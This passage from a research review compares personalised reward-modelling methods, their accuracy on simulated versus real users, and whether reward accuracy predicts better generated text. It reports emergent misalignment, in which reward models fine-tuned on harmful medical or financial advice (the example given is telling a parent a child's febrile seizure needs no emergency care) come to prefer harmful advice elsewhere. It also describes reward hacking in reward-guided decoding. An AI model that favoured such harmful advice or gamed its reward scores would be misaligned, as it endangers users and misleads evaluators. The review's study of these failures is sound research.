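Wang and colleagues worry that training can discourage good answers for minority users when the mean and standard deviation of the rewards come from a mixture of users. In their illustration, answers for majority users have an average reward of 0.8 and answers for minority users 0.3. If three quarters of the answers are for majority users, the overall mean is 0.675. An unusually good answer for a minority user, with a reward of 0.45, is below this mean, so it has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. Training also makes a below-average answer for a majority user, with a reward of 0.7, more likely.

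Subtracting the wrong mean shifts the advantages of all answers for a given user by the same amount. Over many samples these errors cancel, so they mainly add noise, which is worse for minority users because they supply fewer samples to average over. Dividing by a common standard deviation has a more lasting effect. If rewards vary only half as much for minority users as for the majority, the difference between a good and a bad answer counts half as much in training.

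Personalised GRPO (P-GRPO) keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ for each preference group $p$ and calculates the advantage as

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The minority answer with a reward of 0.45 is now 0.15 above its group's average, so training makes it more likely.

However, standard GRPO doesn't mix users in this way. In Wang and colleagues' own formula, it compares several answers to one prompt for one user. P-GRPO instead compares each answer with the group's whole history. For example, if all the answers to a prompt are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from them, whereas P-GRPO treats them as worse than usual for that group.

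A numerical example in the paper is also unconvincing. For groups in which 90%, 50% and 10% of answers are correct, the average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. Wang and colleagues write that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance, but their formula for P-GRPO gives the same three numbers.

In their main experiment, a language model predicts which film a person watched next, given the person's profile and viewing history. The groups are clusters of people with similar ages, genders and occupations. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters.

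| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters with random membership | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

P-GRPO with ten clusters was nearly 4 points more accurate than GRPO, a statistically significant gain. In another comparison, with four candidate films, accuracy rose only 2 points, from 63.8% to 65.8%. VPL was almost as accurate as P-GRPO, but its gap was twice as large. Random clusters removed nearly all of P-GRPO's gain and widened the gap, so cluster membership matters. P-GRPO tolerated some errors, though, and still scored 74.3% with half of the labels random.

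These results are weak evidence that P-GRPO helps with minority preferences. Using ten clusters instead of one raised accuracy but did not narrow the gap, and the comparison doesn't show whether the smallest clusters benefited. With 50 clusters the gap grew to 27 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too little data per cluster. The policy was rewarded for naming the right film, so the experiment did not use a reward model trained on human preferences.

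### Narrow training that spreads

The last kind of instability affects judgements unrelated to the preference being trained. Language models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field can start to behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found the same effect in reward models.

In one study, researchers further trained two strong public reward models on 1,000 preference pairs of medical or financial advice, always labelling the harmful answer as preferred. In one pair, about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever, the "preferred" answer says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department. They trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred.

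The tests used 799 new pairs of advice on eight subjects, including law, careers and home safety, and 800 pairs of answers to open-ended questions such as what to do when bored. The results below are for the reward model built on Llama.

| Further training | Harmful advice scored higher | Average lead of the sound advice | Harmful answer scored higher, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 points | 0.5% |
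| Polite medical answers | 9.5% | 3.0 points | 0.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | −2.6 points | 16.9% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | −3.6 points | 36.9% |

Training on harmful medical advice also reversed the reward model's judgement of most financial and legal advice. This would have been easy to miss in a routine check, because the two harmful models scored only about 5 points lower overall on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The language models behind these reward models were less affected. After DPO training on the same pairs, the Llama model favoured harmful answers in 67 to 71% of cases, up from 25%.

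The polite control is more relevant to ordinary personalisation, because a taste for politeness is harmless. It did not reverse the model's judgements, so the study doesn't show that fitting a reward model to harmless tastes causes emergent misalignment. But the control still scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of pairs, and in about 19% when Puri and Prakash trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. The average lead of the sound advice also shrank from 37 points to 3, which lowers the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing it from almost 100% to about 95%. Puri and Prakash note that the politer answers were often also less specific, and that the harmful answers in the tests were more reassuring. The control may therefore have learned to reward reassurance.

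The researchers trained most versions only once, used reward models from a single developer and did not tune a policy on the results. They also did not use any individual user's real choices, and few users would supply 1,000 preference pairs. The closest case in personalisation would be an individual reward model for someone who consistently prefers reckless medical advice. That model might also give high scores to reckless financial advice, although the user never expressed a preference about money. A shared safety model that screens the answers first would still offer some protection, provided that it is not trained on the user's choices.

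## Tests on the recorded judgements of real people

Personalised reward models show their largest gains in tests on simulated users. On the recorded choices of real people, the same methods rarely beat a good shared model by more than a few percentage points, and sometimes don't beat it.

### What the datasets record

PRISM, the most widely used of the human datasets, dates from 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked, some about their values and some about a controversy. They first rated answers from up to four language models on a sliding scale. The model with the best rating then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person over about five conversations. Because participants didn't judge the same pairs, PRISM can't show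 directly how often two people disagree about an answer.

The models also had to keep their answers under 50 words. This stops length from dominating the ratings, but PRISM can't be used to learn that Ana likes two sentences and Ben likes a full page. After the opening turn, both answers come from the same model, so many pairs are probably close to a tie.

Community Alignment is a newer study with 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used its English-language data and mostly worked with 200 people who had each judged at least 50 pairs. These people judged a median of 225 pairs, roughly ten times as many as in PRISM. Their data are therefore better suited to studying individual tastes, though people who judge hundreds of pairs may not be typical. Eldagla and colleagues don't report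 whether several people judged the same pairs.

Two other sources have few people but more data on each. The Reddit TL;DR summary dataset includes 40 labellers with about 3,750 judgements each. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers, and 38 of its most active visitors made enough choices to test personalisation.

### Asking the same person twice

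Only repeated judgements can separate lasting differences in taste from carelessness and near ties, and few researchers collect them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, only one of which used their stored personal details. A language model had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

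| First judgement | Same answer preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Random choices would give 50%. The rating scale had a middle option, so some of the remaining 32% may be people who no longer saw a difference rather than people who reversed their preference.

A repeat rate limits how well any reward model can do. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $c$, and the two picks are independent, they choose the same answer twice with probability

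$$c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

If $c$ is the same for every pair, a repeat rate of 68% gives $c = 0.8$, so a perfect model of that person would predict 80% of their picks. The repeat rate would also be 68% if people always made the same choice on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, but then a perfect model would predict only 68% of their picks. Any other mixture gives a ceiling between 68% and 80%. The 90% ceiling that Dong and colleagues assumed for human labellers therefore looks too high for pairs like these, although ten people are far too few to be sure.

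For strong preferences, the ceiling is between 74% and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports that a single model for everybody predicted 73% of strong preferences when tested on people whose choices it had never seen. That leaves about 1 to 12 percentage points for personalisation to add.

People seem to answer some other questions more consistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in varying order, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average they changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient. In the first experiment of an earlier, smaller study of the same question, *On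 The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), average consistency fell below 90% for only one of the repeated comparisons.

I wouldn't apply these percentages to choices between two chatbot answers, because choosing between two short lists of medical and personal facts is quite a different task.

 

Keswani and colleagues also looked at why people changed their answers. Some had simplified how they decided over the sessions, for instance by considering fewer features, while others wavered without any pattern. Models of the unstable participants had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models of the stable ones. A fairness audit based only on accuracy would therefore group people who waver with people who have rare but firm tastes, although only the second group would gain from a personalised reward model.

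### Splitting the scorer into common and individual parts

Eldagla and colleagues tested for lasting individual differences by building a reward model whose individual part they could switch off. Reward basis decomposition (RBD) uses weighted sums of shared scoring functions, as LoRe does, but splits each user's weights in two:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the same for the whole population and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from it. Training fits both together, with a separate penalty on the size of each. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves a shared reward model, and the change in accuracy measures how much the individual deviations contribute.

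On Community Alignment, personalisation changed accuracy by 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy was about 67% with or without it, compared with 64% for the existing reward model on which the scorer was built. The participants' choices therefore improved the scorer, but only through the preferences that participants shared.

The result held when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on the deviations, and when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new people, fitting a deviation to five of each person's pairs lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points compared with using the population's weights, and fitting it to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. On PRISM, a scorer fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a scorer fitted to someone else.

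These figures pool all kinds of prompt, so losses on factual questions could hide a gain on political ones. But PRISM's participants were asked to discuss their values and controversial subjects, so individual differences should have been relatively easy to find in their judgements.

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. With 60 invented users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own scorer predicted 91% of choices, while a single scorer for everybody predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues then planted an artificial taste in the real PRISM answers, so that two groups of users wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per person. So a shortage of data can't explain why RBD found no strong, simple differences of taste in PRISM.

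This argument has a gap, because the artificial taste in both controls was a direction in the reward model's own internal representation of the answers, so the representation had to contain it. Real tastes may depend on features that a reward model loses when it is trained to judge general quality. RBD never retrains that representation, and in the experiment by Park and colleagues, personal weights worked better when part of the language model could be retrained. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

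They also found an error in the public code for LoRe. The code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a reward model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. The error inflated the accuracies that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe.

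### Learning where to start

Meta reward modelling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, also uses weighted sums, but it trains the starting weights for quick adjustment. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Give a user the common starting weights and adjust them once, using 10% of that user's training pairs.
2. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the other 90%.
3. Change the starting weights and the shared scoring functions so that this second loss would have been lower.

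In the last step, user $u$'s loss $L_u$ enters as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_u$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the median loss among the users in that round and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight rises. The users whom the model predicts worst therefore count most.

The table gives accuracy averaged over users. All the trained methods start from the same version of an existing reward model, and VPL and GPO add their own networks on top.

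| | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs per person | TL;DR, 150 pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |

MRM beats the shared model by 0.5 points on PRISM and by 1.0 to 1.2 on TL;DR. None of the other personalised methods in the table beats the shared model on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' best result on PRISM is 65.3%, but that run starts from a newer reward model, which is more accurate even without any training.

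MRM did not improve with more than two scoring functions. PReF improved with up to about six on PRISM, but many of the judgements it used were simulated.

Cai and colleagues also report that, on PRISM, MRM averaged 37.9% accuracy for the 10% of users it served worst. The figure fell to 37.5% without the extra weight on hard users and to 35.9% without the trained starting weights. The extra weight is meant to help these users, but it added only 0.4 percentage points.

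Bad luck probably explains much of why this figure is as low as 38%, so it may not mean that the model has these people's tastes backwards. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test pairs, the median in Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM test, the unluckiest 10% would average about 43%. To find out who is badly served, researchers would have to identify the worst-served users on one set of choices and measure the model's accuracy for them on another.

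### Adding answers that nobody has judged

Real users supply few choices, but answers that nobody has judged are easy to produce. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pool of these unjudged answers. It first trains a personalised reward model in the usual way. It then estimates, for each user, how likely the user is to prefer an answer with a given score. It adds the answers with a clear estimate to that user's training examples, discards the rest and trains again.

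This requires comparing scores between prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't support. A model could score the two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and the two answers to another 1 and 0. It may have ranked both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt would score far higher than the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Without this penalty, the extra examples lowered accuracy for users in the main training by 3 to 6.5 points.

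The next table shows accuracy for users included in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, but they are based on human ratings. Each simulated user gives different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

| | PersonalLLM (simulated) | HelpSteer2 (simulated) | TL;DR, 100 pairs (people) | Chatbot Arena (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 81.6% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 80.3% |
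| Shared model | 88.8% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 80.3% |
| LoRe | 94.6% | 69.6% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| MRM | 91.6% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| PerSPL | 95.7% | 71.6% | 70.7% | 83.0% |

PerSPL's 7.5-point gain on TL;DR is the largest here for real people, but it was measured against a weak shared model. That model scored lower than the reward model it was built on, and Cai and colleagues' shared model reached 67.8% in nearly the same test. PerSPL would lead the latter by about 3 points. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL led the shared model by 2.7 points for these users and 2.9 points for new ones, a total of about 16 of the 571 test comparisons.

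Part of this lead may come from the additional data rather than personalisation, because Xu and colleagues didn't test a shared model that also learns from the unjudged answers. Training details also matter. PerSPL without the unjudged answers or the penalty has the same structure as LoRe, yet it scored 69.5% on TL;DR, compared with 65.3% for LoRe. That difference is larger than most of the gains from personalisation on real data.

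### The same summaries with invented and real judgements

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible answers, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to the user's own point. The paper reports 92.8% accuracy on TL;DR for users in the training data and 91.6% for new users who supplied ten choices each. Ordinary DPO scored 58.9% and 55.4%.

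The summaries are real, but the choices between them follow a rule Li and colleagues invented, which is to choose by length alone. With the labellers' actual choices, PAL scored about 66% for both kinds of user in Cai and colleagues' test, and about 57% and 56% in Xu and colleagues'. It did worse than the shared model in both tests. These tests used different underlying language models, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 25 points.

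Chen and colleagues tested PAL on people's real choices between two generated images. PAL predicted 70.0% of the choices, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. But it could beat that model even with a single prototype, meaning without any personalisation. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to the images and had one invented group prefer red and another blue, PAL reached 95% and a shared model 75%. They attribute the uniformity of the real data to strict instructions given to annotators.

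### Tests in which the user doesn't choose

Two recent studies give low figures for personalised scoring, but neither measures how well a model predicts a user's own choices.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it prefers the first answer, and none of those tested scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas.

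Most models in that comparison saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person, so their scores are little evidence of how well they personalise. For models without that information, 76% is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because human raters also found the list-following answers somewhat more helpful in general, by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. A model given the asker's actual list could choose almost perfectly, so the hard part is using a person's history to work out what they want. Adding the history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues got better results by first training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes.

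Zhang and colleagues had three hired annotators, rather than the users themselves, compare generic answers with answers adapted to the users' interests and habits. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other, so the models seem about as good as a fourth annotator. That comparison overstates the models' performance if their target was the average of the three ratings, since an average is less noisy than a single rating. A model that captured everything the annotators had in common could then reach a correlation of roughly 0.77. The reward models were small and had about 1,100 ratings to learn from, so larger ones may do better. The study measures agreement about what should suit a stranger, who might have chosen differently.

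### Why real people bring smaller gains

The gains below are differences in accuracy between a personalised reward model and a shared one.

| Who chose | Data | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | P-SOUPS | P-RLHF | 37 points |
| Simulated users | TL;DR, choices by length | PAL | 34 points |
| Simulated users | PersonalLLM | P-RLHF | 14 points |
| Simulated users | PersonalLLM | PerSPL | 7 points |
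| People | TL;DR | P-RLHF | 4 points |
| People | Chatbot Arena | PerSPL | 3 points |
| People | TL;DR | MRM | 1 point |
| People | PRISM | MRM | 0.5 points |
| People | Community Alignment | RBD | 0 points |

Real people may disagree less than simulated users. The results with planted tastes fit this explanation, because large gains appeared when researchers gave users opposite preferences about the same real texts. TL;DR labellers also agree with the majority on more than 80% of pairs. But planted tastes are also perfectly consistent, so the gains in these experiments could come from disagreement, consistency or both.

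Simulation can also understate the differences between people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate 530 returning PRISM participants, the simulated people were far more alike than the real ones. In the benchmarks with large gains, the designers deliberately built in the variety.

A shortage of data per person is a weaker explanation on its own. The individual part of RBD added nothing even for people with 250 pairs, although 15 pairs were enough to find a strong planted taste. MRM's gain on TL;DR barely changed when each person supplied 150 pairs instead of 100. But Park and colleagues, with thousands of choices from each labeller, found a statistically significant gain. One would expect this pattern if real differences between people are small. If someone's true probability of choosing an answer is 65% and the pool's is 60%, the formula for when a user's own picks beat the pool implies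 that they would have to repeat that comparison about 90 times before their own picks gave the better estimate.

Inconsistency has a more predictable effect. If people repeat their choices 68% of the time, a difference in accuracy between two models shrinks to between 36% and 60% of its original size, assuming that the better model's advantage is spread evenly over clear and unclear pairs. P-RLHF's 14-point advantage on PersonalLLM would shrink to 5 to 8 points. Noise in the training data lowers accuracy further. With a fifth of the simulated choices reversed at random, PerSPL scored about 85% on PersonalLLM, down from 96% in the main test.

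Inconsistency could therefore account for about half of the difference between simulated and real users, if the ten people who judged chatbot answers twice are at all typical. That isn't enough to reduce 14 points to the half-point on PRISM or the zero on Community Alignment. The rest fits best with real users differing less in taste than simulated users do, and too little for a few dozen choices per person to reveal.

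## Whether better reward scores produce better text

Accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers, but users see only the text that a language model writes under the reward model's influence. Ana's personal scorer could rank two replies about heat pumps correctly and still be a poor guide for writing a third. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested six personalised methods on both preference pairs and generated text, and found that accuracy was almost useless for predicting which method would write better.

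### Guiding a language model token by token

Tuning a separate policy for every user costs too much, and Rezk and colleagues consider best-of-N sampling too slow for a chatbot. They therefore tested reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and consults the reward model while it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens and gives each candidate $v$ the score

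$$s(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}v, u)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_{<t}v$ is that text with the candidate added, and $w$ sets the reward model's influence. The candidate with the highest score joins the text.

Suppose the language model gives "moves" a probability of 0.5 and "is" a probability of 0.3, and Ana's reward model scores the resulting texts 1.2 and 1.9. With $w = 1$, "moves" gets $-0.69 + 1.2 = 0.51$ and "is" gets $-1.20 + 1.9 = 0.70$, so the reply continues with "is".

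Most reward models are trained on complete answers, but reward-guided decoding needs scores for unfinished ones. *GenARM* (2024) identifies this mismatch as a source of errors. Finishing the answer for each candidate token before scoring it would avoid the problem but take much more computation. Even scoring unfinished answers is slow, because the reward model must score every candidate at every step, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points out. With ten candidates per step, a 200-token reply requires 2,000 scores.

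### Ranking pairs and matching what users write

Rezk and colleagues distinguish the usual accuracy, which they call reward accuracy, from policy accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher decoding score. This score includes the language model's own probabilities, so a reward model can rank a pair correctly and still fail on policy accuracy if the language model gives the other answer a much higher probability.

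Rezk and colleagues judged generated text, which neither accuracy measures, by comparing it with the user's own text. They mainly used ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 100.

### Accuracy on PRISM

The reward models for PRISM had half a billion parameters. They learned from 1,232 participants with about 22 preference pairs each and then adapted to 139 new participants with about 15 pairs each. The policy accuracies in the table are for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

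| | Reward accuracy, one pair per user | Reward accuracy, all test pairs | Policy accuracy, one pair per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| Small network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% | 58.0% |
| PAL | not reported | 62.5% | not reported |

The shared model has the highest reward accuracy in both tests. Rezk and colleagues base their main comparison on one test pair per user, because measuring policy accuracy takes so much computing. The shared model scores 77.9% on these 139 pairs, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, and 64.5% on the full test set. The standard error is too small to explain the difference, so the single pairs were probably easier than average. On the full set, the shared model leads the best personalised method by only 1.8 points.

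A reanalysis of PRISM helps explain why personalised methods had so little to gain. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted participants' unseen choices from features of the answers, such as length and formatting. Personal information improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how much they valued length, but their few conversations were not enough to estimate these differences well.

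VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM only with the two smallest language models, though Rezk and colleagues emphasise that it came first despite its lower reward accuracy. It led the shared model by 1.9 and 1.2 points, and both leads are smaller than the standard deviation between VPL's own training runs. With the two larger models, the shared model was slightly ahead.

### How little reward accuracy helps in choosing a method

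Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the link between reward accuracy and policy accuracy. Tau is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order. A tau of 1 means that the measures always agree, and 0 means that they agree on half the pairs. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on PRISM and TL;DR. Without ties, this would mean that the method with the higher reward accuracy also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% to 66% of pairs.

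A developer who used reward accuracy to choose between PReF and VPL for the PRISM users would choose the wrong method for decoding. PReF's reward accuracy is 6 points higher than VPL's, but its policy accuracy is 5 points lower with the largest language model and 9 points lower with the smallest.

Each of these correlations is based on only eight methods, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain. If the two accuracies were unrelated, a tau of at least 0.3 in either direction would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A weak link would not be surprising, because Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already found one for ordinary reward models. In their synthetic experiments, policies tuned on equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently.

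### LoRe's success on TL;DR

On TL;DR, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. The unguided language models scored 62% to 65%, and no guided method other than LoRe beat them at any size. PAL had a higher reward accuracy, 87%, but Rezk and colleagues could not use it for decoding.

These figures are hard to believe for real TL;DR labellers. In the tests described earlier, much larger reward models predicted at most about 71% of those labellers' choices, and the models here had fewer than 200 million parameters. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, and they gave LoRe two scoring functions. The data therefore probably use the invented preferences for longer or shorter summaries on which PAL had also done well. If so, LoRe's success is not evidence about the people who labelled TL;DR.

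### Titles by real researchers

PRISM and TL;DR don't contain answers written by the users themselves, so Rezk and colleagues built a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles. Each prompt is an abstract, the preferred answer is the title its author gave it, and the rejected answer is the title of a similar abstract by somebody else. In an earlier version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise them by their style. The final dataset has 485 researchers for training and 126 new ones for testing, with about 49 pairs each.

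The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters. One row reports a variant of LoRe that alternates between updating the user weights and updating the scoring functions.

| | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
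| LoRe, alternating updates | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model is 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each are equally close to the real ones. PReF ranks pairs barely better than chance, yet its titles score only 0.2 ROUGE-1 points lower. Across all the methods, both kinds of accuracy had at most a slight negative correlation with ROUGE-1.

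Rezk and colleagues conclude that good ranking does not lead to good writing, but a simpler explanation is that the reward models hardly affected the writing. The ROUGE-1 scores for the shared model and LoRe were within 0.03 points of each other with each of four language models. Two reward models that rank so many titles differently would be unlikely to produce such close scores if they substantially changed the choice of words. The researchers chose the weight $w$ partly by ROUGE-1 and fluency, which would favour a small weight if strong guidance made the titles worse. If the reward models did have little effect, the experiment still shows that this kind of guidance is useless for titles, but it provides little evidence on whether a more accurate reward model would be a better guide where guidance does affect the text.

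Scores for VPL and the LoRe variant varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 14.2 and 8.4 points, compared with at most about 0.2 for the other methods in the table. If there were three runs, two normal ones at 45.8 and a failed one at 21.2 would give exactly VPL's average and standard deviation. A developer who trains VPL once could therefore get either an ordinary system or a broken one.

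Pref-LaMP is also a doubtful test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often pick the right one by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This is probably why the shared model does so well. ROUGE-1 has a similar weakness, since it gives a low score to a title that uses different words, even if the author would have liked it just as much.

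### Examples in the prompt

The best titles came from few-shot prompting, which uses no reward model. Retrieving examples relevant to the new abstract worked better than picking them at random. Retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 ROUGE-1 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.7 at 3 billion. The two smaller language models scored about 1.5 points lower with examples than with the best reward model, presumably because they are less able to learn from a prompt.

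Rezk and colleagues recommend adding retrieved examples to the prompt for any language model with at least 3 billion parameters, which includes almost every chatbot. Some of the gain from these examples may come from showing the model what a paper title looks like rather than what the particular researcher likes. Comparing prompts that contain the researcher's own titles with prompts that contain someone else's would separate the two effects.

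### Reward models that judge their own text

Many earlier studies of reward-guided decoding judged the guided text with the same reward model that had guided it. Rezk and colleagues repeated this test on Pref-LaMP, counting how often each reward model scored its own guided title above the unguided one. The shared reward model did so in 99.9% of cases. The *GenARM* reward model, which learns to score individual tokens, did so in 99.8% to 100% of cases, but with three of the four language models, its guided titles were slightly further from the real titles than the unguided ones were.

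Evaluating text with the same reward model that guided decoding is circular. Decoding searches for text that the model scores highly, so a high score afterwards only confirms that the search worked. If the model overrates some kinds of text, decoding can exploit that error, and the final score will repeat it. Raising the score without giving people what they prefer is called reward hacking.

The clearest case of better reward scores accompanying worse text is a second shared model, which averages its reward over all tokens. With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, its reported win rate was 97%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 43.8 to 32.8. VPL's reported win rate was only about 50%. A developer who ranked methods by win rate would therefore put some of those that produce the worst text near the top.

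Using a language model as the judge removes the direct circularity, but a weaker form can remain. Zhang and colleagues had five language models both write and judge personalised answers. The models that most often mentioned facts about the user, with phrases like "given your interest in machine learning", also tended to reward such mentions most when judging. Human annotators were almost indifferent to these mentions.

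### Choosing between finished answers

Rezk and colleagues tested only small reward models and one decoding technique, so larger reward models or best-of-N sampling might still produce better text. They also had to reimplement the methods, adapting PReF to score single texts instead of pairs and training LoRe without the strong existing reward model it normally builds on. Their version of LoRe's simplest setup matched the original's corrected accuracy on PRISM, 55.6%, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain that result.

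Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tried best-of-N on five writing tasks, including the same kind of paper titles. For a reward model whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true quality of the answers, they derive the approximate quality of the chosen answer:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\, c\,\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates, $\sigma$ is how much their quality varies, and $c$ is a constant. A correlation of 0.4 gives 40% of the gain from perfect selection. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 5 to 30 increases it by only 45%.

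When choosing titles, a shared reward model did no better than picking at random. Its scores correlated negatively with quality for 46% of abstracts, compared with 37% for reward models trained on one user each. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but scores unrelated to quality would correlate negatively about half the time, so the shared model had probably learned almost nothing useful for choosing titles. On product reviews, individual reward models gave nearly the same score to everything for a quarter of users.

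Zhang and He's remedy is a reward model for each user that predicts both a quality $m$ and a variance $v$ for every answer. If the true quality is $q$, its main loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(q-m)^2}{2v}$$

When an answer's quality is hard to predict, the model can lower its loss by raising $v$, which reduces that example's effect on $m$. Choosing the answer with the highest $m$ from 30 candidates closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

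Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, also got better text from a learned scorer, a small network that takes as input the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the answer. On nine datasets, the answers it selected were closer to the user's own writing than those selected by four general reward models with about 8 billion parameters. Using the scorer to guide decoding at uncertain tokens achieved only part of the gain from best-of-N.

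Both remedies learn from the language model's own candidates and from numerical scores for their similarity to the user's writing. Using the model's own candidates avoids a problem described in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), that accuracy measured on other models' answers can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's own. Using similarity scores makes the test easier, because the scorers are trained on nearly the same measure that is later used to evaluate them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports gains on a related measure too, but that measure also counts shared words. A service can use this training only if its users have written similar texts, and Ana has never written an explanation of heat pumps.

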